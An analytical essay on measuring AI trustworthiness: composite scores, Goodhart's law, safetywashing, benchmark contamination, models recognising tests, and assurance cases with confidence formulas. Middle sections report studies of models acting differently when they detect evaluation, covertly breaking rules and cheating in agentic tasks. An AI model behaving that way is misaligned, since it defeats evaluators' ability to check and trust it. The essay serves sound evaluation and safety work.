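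Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, makes a case for using combined scores in regulation. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must have a high-risk system assessed again after a substantial modification. If every small drop in accuracy or transparency counted, Ferrario argues, regulators would face constant needless alarms. He proposes an overall trustworthiness level with a few steps, so that small changes do not affect the level but a larger or combined decline triggers a new assessment. He compares this to Euro NCAP's star ratings for cars.

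The comparison with Euro NCAP helps Ferrario's case less than it seems to, because Euro NCAP sets minimum results in each area for each number of stars. A car can't make up for failing to protect pedestrians by protecting its driver. Ferrario would accept a temporary decline in one quality if the others stayed high. For a prescription assistant, that could mean tolerating more wrong doses because the explanations had improved. He cites Rabanser and colleagues as an example of his approach, but they kept safety out of their average for this kind of reason.

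Ferrario does not think any set of weights is right for every system. He wants providers to ensure that their weights, metrics and formulas are "explicitly declared and justified" in a standard format, so that regulators can check them. In one of his examples, a vendor offers two border-control systems that identify people equally accurately, and charges far more for one because it scores higher on the vendor's index of "system operational adequacy". The difference in scores comes from processing speed, which hardly matters when passengers are standing in a queue, but an official who saw only the index might pay the higher price.

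A developer that declares its weights could still try many sets and publish the one that ranks its product first. Raza and colleagues' rule that evaluators must fix the weights before scoring would make this harder. Publishing the separate scores helps even more, because each buyer can then apply its own weights. Some organisations publish only the separate scores. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, lists results for each of its 17 benchmarks separately. Its November 2026 report on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon gives a 5.7% chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons, and says the model cheated in 8.0% of runs when working as an agent on ordinary tasks. Averaging these two figures would have no obvious benefit.

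### Four ways a target can fail

Once a score affects sales or reputations, people try to raise it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This can happen in several ways, and each needs a different remedy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four of them.

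In the **regressional** case, choosing the highest score tends to select for luck, because every score contains some. Suppose ten assistants all handle 90% of requests correctly, and the clinic tests each of them on 100 requests. The best will probably score about 95%. The clinic will then be disappointed when that assistant handles only about 90% of requests correctly in use, even though nobody has cheated. Testing the winner again on new requests would correct the estimate.

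**Extremal.** A relationship that holds among ordinary products can break down at the extremes. Among typical assistants, those that refer more requests to a doctor may well be safer, but an assistant that refers every request gives the doctor too many to read. The clinic can guard against this by checking how well the indicator tracks safety at the extreme values being rewarded.

A score used as a target can fail for a causal reason, because an indicator can be correlated with a quality without causing it. Careful developers tend to write thorough documentation, so it is a fair sign of a good product. If a clinic starts to require it, careless developers will write it too, and their products will be no safer. To find out whether raising an indicator improves the quality, somebody has to raise the indicator and measure the quality separately.

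In the **adversarial** case, a developer deliberately exploits the gap between the indicator and the quality, for instance by training an assistant on the clinic's test questions. More data of the same kind won't help, because the developer will have prepared for that too. The clinic needs a test the developer can't predict.

The four can occur together. If a clinic picks the highest-scoring of 50 products, and some of the developers have studied the test, the winning score will reflect luck and preparation as well as any real quality.

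### Safety scores that track capability

A developer can also raise a safety score without aiming at it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general capability. They gathered 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Their capability score was the weighted combination of those tests that best captured the differences between models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then correlated the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tended to do worse on the benchmark.

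| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Replies that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Little harm or power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

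Since the capability score accounts for 71% of the variation in the 12 tests, a typical test would have a correlation of roughly 84% with it (the square root of 0.71). The correlations for ETHICS and TruthfulQA are close to that, so both behaved much like additional capability tests. A company that trained a bigger model could expect better results on both and advertise them as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

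Rabanser and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how predictable an agent is. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a purer measure of calibration had only a 20.1% correlation. A high "predictability" score may therefore mainly reflect the agent's accuracy.

A defender of these benchmarks could reply that making a system more capable often makes it safer. An assistant that understands patients better will mix up fewer medicines, and the clinic benefits whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, but note that they could also do more harm if misused. I think their result matters most for deciding who deserves credit for safety improvements.

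A developer that has only built a bigger model has not found a new way to make models safe. Harms that grow with capability, such as sycophancy, will not disappear on their own. A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because a benchmark that measures nothing meaningful would also have one.

Ren and colleagues recommended that builders of safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with capability. Practice has varied since then. Artificial Analysis plots its safety index against a measure of models' intelligence, so readers can see how the two are related. But Raza and colleagues' 2026 framework still uses TruthfulQA as its main test of factuality and counts the result towards safety.

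### Leaked questions and hidden tests

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programming, was no longer useful. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These faults compound each other, because a model that has memorized the accepted solution can pass a faulty check that a better programmer would fail.

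Raza and colleagues discard a benchmark's result if their measure of contamination reaches 0.40. A result below that threshold could still be considerably inflated. For example, a model that had memorised 39% of the questions and could answer 80% of the rest would score about 88% instead of 80%.

The obvious remedy is to hide the questions. MLCommons has 12,000 public prompts per language for practice and another 12,000 private ones for the official test, and Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private. A large gap between a model's public and private results would suggest that it had memorised the public ones. But hiding questions has costs:

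- Outsiders can't look for mistakes in a test they can't see. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public.
- A tester who runs a model through its developer's own service has to send the questions there, so they stay secret only if the developer doesn't keep or use them.
- Public practice questions let developers prepare for the style of the hidden ones, even if they never see them.

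Testers can also replace the questions regularly. Gray Swan gets new attacks from public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. But if the new questions are harder, every model's score will fall, and the models may seem to have become less safe. Keeping some old questions in each test allows a comparison, but those are the most likely to have leaked.

### Models that recognise a test

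Even a new, secret test can mislead if the model can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Models have become far more capable since then, so they may well have closed the gap.

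*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Bronson Schoen and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, they found that awareness of a test made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

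The same could happen at the clinic. Suppose the assistant makes errors in 3% of ordinary requests but only 1% of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of the tests. The clinic would measure an error rate of 1.4% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3%), less than half the real one. Running more tests of the same kind would make the clinic more confident in this figure without correcting it.

More realistic tests should help. Staff could base invented requests on old ones, keeping the original spelling mistakes and incomplete records, and avoid names like "Test Patient 17". Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Training the model to stop making such remarks might remove the evidence without changing the behaviour.

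The clinic's best check is probably to have a pharmacist review a random sample of real renewals after the assistant has handled them. The assistant can't treat the sampled renewals differently, because nobody chooses them until afterwards. But by then some of the prescriptions may have reached patients, so the clinic can't use this check to decide whether the assistant is safe enough to start using.

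## Assurance cases as an alternative to scores

Before a clinic switches on its prescription assistant, it has no real renewals to review, only test results, audits and the developer's documents. Somebody has to explain why these are good enough, and an assurance case is that explanation in writing. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by SCSC, a British club of safety engineers, defines it as a "reasoned and compelling argument", backed by evidence, that a system will do what it is meant to do in a particular use and setting. If the argument is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case.

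An assurance case begins with a top claim, a statement that is either true or false. The context specifies what the claim covers, such as the product version and its users. The writer divides the top claim into sub-claims, and divides those again until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it. Unlike a score, a case also includes an explanation, at every step, of why the sub-claims, if true, are enough to establish the claim above them.

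Engineers used to write safety cases entirely in prose. The University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)* says this made them unclear and hard to follow. Researchers at York developed GSN in the early 1990s to show the argument as a diagram. Claims, which GSN calls goals, go in rectangles, references to evidence go in circles, and the reasoning that connects a goal to the goals below it goes in parallelograms. Other shapes hold the context, the assumptions and the reasons for particular choices. Arrows show what supports what, and they can't form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

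The other common notation, described in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* by the safety consultancy Adelard, has only the three elements in its name. Adelard lets writers leave out the argument where the reasoning is obvious, but often recommends including it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes claim trees, which look much like CAE diagrams, as a simplified form of GSN. The notation matters less than the content, and SCSC warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

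### A case for the prescription assistant

"The assistant is trustworthy" would be a hopeless top claim, because nobody could say what evidence would settle it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top claim identify the versions of the system and its model, the tasks, the tools, the setting, who has authority over what, and the criteria for acceptable risk. The clinic might write:

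*Until 30 June, version 4 of the assistant, with its current language model and database, can renew 12 named blood-pressure medicines for this clinic's adult patients without a doctor's approval, within the clinic's written limits on risk.*

A wrong renewal could arise because the assistant makes a mistake or because the patient's record is out of date, and the pharmacist may or may not stop it. The clinic therefore uses three sub-claims:

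| Sub-claim | Evidence | What the reasoning assumes |
|---|---|---|
| If the record is right, the assistant renews a wrong medicine or dose less than once in 10,000 requests | It handled 30,000 past requests, and a pharmacist who checked them found no such error | Future requests will resemble past ones |
| When a hospital stops a medicine, the record shows this within one working day | An auditor traced 500 hospital letters and found that staff had entered every one in time | The 500 letters are a fair sample of all those the clinic receives |
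| The pharmacist stops at least nine in ten wrong renewals | The pharmacist stopped 190 of the 200 that the clinic planted | Planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones |

The first row uses the 3/n bound, and the other two use simple counts. The assurance case does not combine these results into one score. The three success rates are 100%, 100% and 95%, and their average, about 98%, would not measure any specific property. If the pharmacist had stopped only 120 of the 200 wrong renewals, the average would still be 87%, but the third sub-claim would be false and the top claim would no longer be supported.

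Now suppose a receptionist mentions that some hospital letters arrive as scanned images in a mailbox that nobody opens. The auditor chose the 500 letters from those staff had opened, so the sample could not include these. Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater. It removes the support for the second sub-claim and makes the other two much less reassuring. The first sub-claim applies only when the record is right. The pharmacist checks renewals against the same record, so a missing notice would mislead both the pharmacist and the assistant.

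The measurements are as good as they were before the receptionist spoke, and a composite score would not have changed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence and common causes of failure. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) notes that diverse evidence need not be independent.

The clinic could have someone read the mailbox every morning, or narrow the top claim to patients who have not been to hospital for a year. If it does neither, the case fails. The evaluator then records a judgement in words. In slides, NCC Group (2024) suggests a signed statement, beginning "On the basis of this case", that the system is adequately safe or that it is unsafe.

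### From nuclear plants to language models

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In the 1970s a British committee on workplace safety explained that lists of compulsory precautions were not enough, because companies followed them without thinking and the lists were often out of date by the time they became law. Under a safety case regime, a company has to find its own hazards and show how it controls them. Britain also extended the approach to the railways and, in 1992, to offshore oil and gas, four years after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people. By 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

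The method came to AI through driverless vehicles. Under UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, the maker of an autonomous vehicle should argue in a safety case that the vehicle is safe. Pan and colleagues set out a similar document, which they call a "reliability case", for the test cars in California. It includes the failure definition, operating envelope and evidence that they require for any reliability claim, along with a plan for monitoring the cars and a statement of the evidence's limits.

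*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a revised method, describes existing assurance cases as "floundering" when applied to autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Researchers have since adapted the approach, for example in AMLAS, a method for building assurance cases for machine-learned components.

Safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have attracted interest since 2024. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety policies, and that the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic that year. The institute's researchers have written templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot give attackers dangerous help with hacking. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, and outside researchers later reviewed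 the case.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), a group that includes some of those reviewers, used DeepMind's case as a starting point in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagined a robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write code for its products, and worked out what its safety case would need. They concluded that customers would benefit from a ready-made case for the underlying model that they could build into their own, but that frontier developers do not currently supply one. The clinic has the same problem, because it can test the assistant but knows little about how an outside developer trained the language model inside it.

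Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety tradition, think much of the work on frontier models uses the method's name without enough of its substance. Their main complaint is that this work concentrates on the moment of release. A developer tests a finished model, finds nothing alarming and argues that the model is therefore safe. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test flights don't crash. They also criticise a template that places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two.

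They sketch an alternative whose top claim is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Under this claim they consider two hazards, deception by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction. Their argument for each relies on controls during development, at release and afterwards, which covers far more of a model's life than tests at the end. But the top claim, as worded, is much broader than the clinic's, and a reviewer could reasonably ask why two hazards are enough to support it.

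### Twelve ways to calculate confidence

A regulator who reads an assurance case has to decide how strongly to believe it, and since the 1990s researchers have proposed formulas for this. An analyst typically rates each piece of evidence, and the formula combines the ratings through each step of the argument to calculate confidence in the top claim. The NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016; journal version 2017) examined 12 such techniques from 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used theories that separate disbelief in a claim from ignorance about it, and one used weighted averages.

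Graydon and Holloway reproduced each technique's worked example where they could, then changed it slightly and looked for an implausible result. They found one for nine of the 12 techniques. They could not test the other three this way, because two had no worked example they could reproduce and the third's example was unsuitable for building a fair variation.

Six techniques let good evidence hide bad or missing evidence. Three gave very different answers depending on how the analyst divided up the hazards. One technique did both, in a case with 21 hazards:

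| Version of the case | Calculated support for "all hazards dealt with" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable evidence on every hazard | 0.80 | Acceptable |
| The evidence on one hazard is nearly worthless | 0.77 | Acceptable |
| The same weak evidence, but the analyst lists 19 of the other hazards as one | 0.08 | Unacceptable |

The last two rows describe the same system with the same evidence. Only the list is different.

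Some failures affected only one technique. One technique has the analyst answer questions about the people who compiled a list of hazards, such as whether someone independent checked the list and whether there is information on their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two incompetent engineers who check each other's work. The answers could all be "yes", since a long record of incompetence is information on competence, and the technique would produce very high confidence in the list. With another technique, lowering confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence that the system was safe only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

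Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique may work well in ordinary cases and fail only in contrived ones, but they want evidence for this and found very little. Most proposals came with a single example that gave a sensible answer. One team ran an experiment with 31 master's students, but apparently used the same answers to tune its formula and to test it. Another surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation, and 13 agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, but they had no data on its accuracy.

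Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests for any future technique that quantifies confidence in an assurance case. Different analysts should get similar results from the same case. Different but equally acceptable cases for the same system should also get similar results. Systems whose cases receive high confidence should have fewer accidents.

### Judging the argument before calculating

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, think most of these failures happen because the formulas are used for several jobs at once. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first look for defeaters, and either answer each one or record it as a doubt too small to matter. They then check that every claim follows from the claims below it. They calculate confidence only if the case passes both steps.

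On this view, the case with one nearly worthless piece of evidence would never reach the calculation, because no assessor would accept the claim that depends on it. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) go through Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples and argue that none of them works against their own method.

They also admit that their own earlier formulas were of limited use. One multiplied the confidence in every sub-claim and the other added up the doubts, so a long argument always ended with very low confidence, whatever its structure. The new method uses a different formula depending on what the sub-claims do:

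- **Different evidence for the same claim.** Multiply the doubts. If testing leaves a 5% doubt and an analysis of the code leaves a 10% doubt, together they leave 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%.
- **Separate parts of the risk.** Take a weighted average. If three groups of hazards carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in them is 90%, 95% and 80%, the result is 90.5%.
- **Steps that must all succeed.** Multiply the confidences. A developer might claim that it can take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week, in three steps that begin with detecting an attack. With 95% confidence in each step, the result is about 86%.

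The first formula assumes that the two kinds of evidence fail independently. If assessors are only 90% confident of this, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%. This is odd, because testing alone gave 95%, and by their own formula for evidence that overlaps completely, adding the analysis can't reduce confidence below that.

Bloomfield and Rushby have a better, though incomplete, answer on dividing up hazards. Graydon and Holloway point out that if confidence is 95% in one sub-claim and 50% in another, a simple average gives 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten sub-claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, but their weighted average is a more convincing reply. The ten sub-claims would share the weight of the original, so the result would stay at 72.5%. But somebody has to estimate how much of the risk each hazard carries, and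 the formula provides no way to check that estimate.

The larger difficulty is that the defence still relies on people for the hardest work, which is judging whether a case is sound. Competent assessors could have judged the clinic's case sound, and then calculated a high confidence in it, before the receptionist mentioned the mailbox. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with derivations and worked examples, but don't report any of the three tests that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

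The new formulas come with more modest claims than the older proposals did. Soundness and the search for doubts remain the main criteria, and the calculation is for comparing arguments, finding weak branches and deciding where more evidence is worth the cost. Bloomfield and Rushby had already argued that no single measurement can capture confidence, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applied Assurance 2.0 to AI before the new formulas came out, also notes that the values mean little in absolute terms and are only for comparison.

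That is a sensible use, and avoiding numbers has its own dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when managers relied on reassuring risk figures despite engineers' serious concerns about its seals in cold weather. Practitioners still seem unconvinced by numbers. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 of them and found doubts about whether a careful assessment can be "reduced to a number".

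Work on the calculations continues. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give every claim three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* observations in favour and *s* against, the usual formulas are:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

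If the prescription assistant passes all of 8 tests, belief is 0.80 and uncertainty is 0.20. If it passes all of 98, belief is 0.98 and uncertainty is 0.02. These numbers are useful because a plain success rate would be 100% in both cases. Suppose, though, that the clinic receives two reports on the same 8 tests. An analyst who treats them as independent will count 16 successes and raise belief to 0.89, while one who notices the overlap will leave it at 0.80. The method has a formula for each situation, but a person has to know which one applies. Herd and colleagues illustrate the method with a simple example, which is the kind of support Graydon and Holloway found too weak.

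### Bias, paperwork and missing evidence

A team that sets out to show a system is safe tends to notice whatever supports that conclusion. In 2006 a fire brought down a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people preparing it had assumed that a plane with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

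The usual reply is to make criticism of the case part of the process. SCSC considers it essential to review a case critically for bias, and its 2021 standard added symbols for drawing objections into the diagram. Assurance 2.0 goes further and requires a search for defeaters. This should help if the people searching want to find something. A developer's own staff could list a dozen trivial doubts, answer them all and leave out the mailbox. The clinic would do better to ask a pharmacist from another clinic to try to refute the case, and to let that person talk to the receptionist.

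Some critics have proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which set out the dangers. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this. A risk case could also be one-sided, though a clinic could reasonably ask for both kinds of case.

People may also write a case mainly to get it past a reviewer. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raises the related objection that cases for frontier AI are bad for people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case is a way of collecting evidence, because engineers start it at the beginning of development and keep changing it until the product is retired. If the clinic had drafted its second sub-claim before buying the assistant, somebody would have had to find out where hospital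 letters go. A consultant writing the same page the week before launch might only have looked for a figure to put in it.

Language models make this problem worse, since they can produce a fluent, well-organised case that nobody at the company understands. Barrett and colleagues argue that the existence of a safety case may therefore no longer be evidence of understanding. They want the decision-maker to sign a statement that their understanding is sufficient, with evidence that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The decision-maker would also have to list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

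For example, an examiner could ask the clinic's manager what would happen if notices of stopped medicines no longer reached the database. Someone who understood the case would answer that the assistant and the pharmacist would both miss the problem. Barrett and colleagues designed tests like this for their imaginary robot company but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers, so it isn't clear how well they work or how easily a manager could rehearse the answers.

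The most serious criticism of assurance cases is that there is little direct evidence that they prevent harm. Graydon and Holloway note that researchers have little to study, because accidents are rare and companies generally keep their safety arguments confidential. Feakins and colleagues note that the argument for using safety cases in AI relies on their decades of use in dangerous industries. That record does not show how much the cases contributed to safety, because industries that adopted them often got stronger regulators, better equipment and new managers at around the same time, usually after a disaster.

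It is hard to show that assurance cases prevent accidents, but other ways of reviewing safety face much the same difficulty. This is a weak reason to prefer a composite score, which has no better record of preventing accidents, but it is a good reason to test smaller claims about assurance cases. For example, researchers could give 40 pharmacists the same evidence about a prescription assistant, with one fault in the details, a mailbox that nobody opens. Half would receive the evidence as a structured assurance case and half as an ordinary report, and the researchers would count how many in each group found the fault. The result would show whether assurance cases help people notice faults, though not whether they save lives.
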